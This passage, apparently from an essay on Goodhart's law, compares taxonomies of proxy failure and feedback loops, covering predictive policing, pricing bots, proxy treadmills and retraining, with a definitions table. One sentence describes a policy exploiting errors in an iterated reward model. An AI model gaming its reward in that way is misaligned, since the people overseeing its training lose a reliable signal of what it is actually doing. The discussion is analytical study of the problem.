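Manheim is one of several authors who have come close to proposing a category for loops. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) discusses systems whose designers validate a metric partly on outputs that the system helped to produce, such as crime prediction systems. Manheim leaves these systems out of his list of failures because they may involve overoptimization only indirectly. Yet he also calls this kind of problem a case of "model insufficiency", a subtype of extremal failure in which a simplified model omits something that becomes important under optimization.

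Model insufficiency describes part of the patrol example, because the police forecast omits the number of patrols. But the forecast can go wrong without any extreme values, as happens in the urn model when two districts have equal crime rates.

Manheim's list includes "accidental steering", in which several parties, none of whom has to be an adversary, change a system in ways that at least one of them did not expect. In one of his examples, two automated sellers on Amazon each set their price by a simple formula based on the other's price, and the price of a biology book reached tens of millions of dollars. Suppose that one seller charges 1.3 times the other's price and the other charges 0.99 times the first's. Each cycle multiplies the price by 1.287, so a 50-dollar book would cost about 15 million dollars after 50 cycles. If the product of the two multipliers were below 1, the price would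 fall toward zero instead. Accidental steering describes how the loop starts, but where it ends depends on that product, just as the pollster's success depended on the slope.

Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* comes closest to defining performativity. The post classifies Goodhart failures by which part of a causal model is wrong and how it came to be wrong. In a "non-interference failure", the model would have been right if the person using it had not acted on it. The post adds that, strictly speaking, acting on a correct causal model cannot make it wrong, so a model that seems to fail this way must have left something out. Lucas made a similar point about economic models that omit expectations.

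This category covers a bank whose interest rates affect whether borrowers default. It does not yet cover retraining, because the typology assumes that learning ends before action begins. Mateusz expects the ideas to carry over to continuous learning but leaves that for later work.

John and colleagues describe the repeated process directly. They use the term "proxy treadmill", from earlier work by McCoy and Haig, for an arms race in which agents find cheaper ways to produce a proxy and the regulator responds by demanding more of it or by adding new requirements. They list three results:

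- **Instability.** Agents keep finding new ways to exploit the proxy, so the system may never settle.
- **Escalation.** The regulator requires higher levels of the same proxy, as with inflated school grades.
- **Elaboration.** The regulator adds new criteria, such as extracurricular activities when grades no longer separate applicants.

The process does not require intent. Early in pregnancy, mothers' bodies originally used a hormone as a sign that the embryo was healthy. Embryos then evolved to produce a hormone that imitates it, and several rounds of this appear to have led to the very large amounts that embryos now produce and mothers require.

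A treadmill requires a conflict of interest, and drivers and a navigation service don't have one. But John and colleagues discuss one case in which the standard also changes. In the theory of runaway sexual selection, peacocks' large tails and peahens' preference for them pass to the same offspring. A peahen that preferred small tails would have sons that other peahens found unattractive, so large tails can remain an advantage even if they no longer indicate health. Similarly, an image model and its users' tastes can settle on whichever subject had an early lead.

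El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not propose a category. They mathematically link the strength of a Goodhart effect to how often the proxy and the goal differ by a very large amount, and they suggest that feedback loops are likely to make it particularly difficult to align a system with its goal. They recommend more research on measures that can withstand these effects.

### What each definition implies

One way to keep the four categories is to read "causal" as broadly as the 2018 wording allows. This reading covers most cases in which features, outcomes or records change, and it suggests a useful remedy, which is to estimate the effects of the institution's own actions, for example with random patrols. The narrower 2017 definition still covers the rewarded savings, but patrol records are harder to include because the police are not trying to increase real crime by increasing recorded crime.

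Another way is to apply the categories one round at a time. An iterated reward model might have an extremal failure in the first round and a causal one in the second, as the policy exploits a new error. This describes each round correctly, but it cannot show whether the rounds converge, cycle or lock in. Determining that requires the stability condition from the theory of repeated retraining.

One can also deny that accurate but harmful predictions are Goodhart failures. Whether they are depends on the definition of a Goodhart failure, as the table shows for four cases. The radiotherapy column describes the hospital's model after retraining, when its forecasts are correct.

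| Definition of a Goodhart failure | Gamed credit score | Crowded road | Radiotherapy forecast | Tastes that follow a feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization makes the relationship between proxy and goal collapse (Manheim and Garrabrant) | Yes | Yes, if a forecast counts as a proxy | No, if the forecast is the proxy | Only for earlier tastes |
| Attempts to reach a goal through an imperfect proxy often fail (a broader option in *Some Comments*) | Yes | Yes, if a forecast counts as a proxy | Yes, if the goal is survival | Only for earlier tastes |
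| The result disappoints, and a different action would have been better (Mateusz) | Yes | Yes | No, because the result matches the forecast | Only if the site meant to serve earlier tastes |

The radiotherapy answer in the top row changes if the proxy is the model's accuracy instead of its forecast. A hospital may choose accurate models because, in its experience, they have helped patients more. If it then adopts a model whose accuracy rises as more patients die, the relationship between accuracy and benefit has collapsed, and the case fits Manheim and Garrabrant's general definition. Someone who says the hospital only wanted correct forecasts has to conclude that nothing went wrong.
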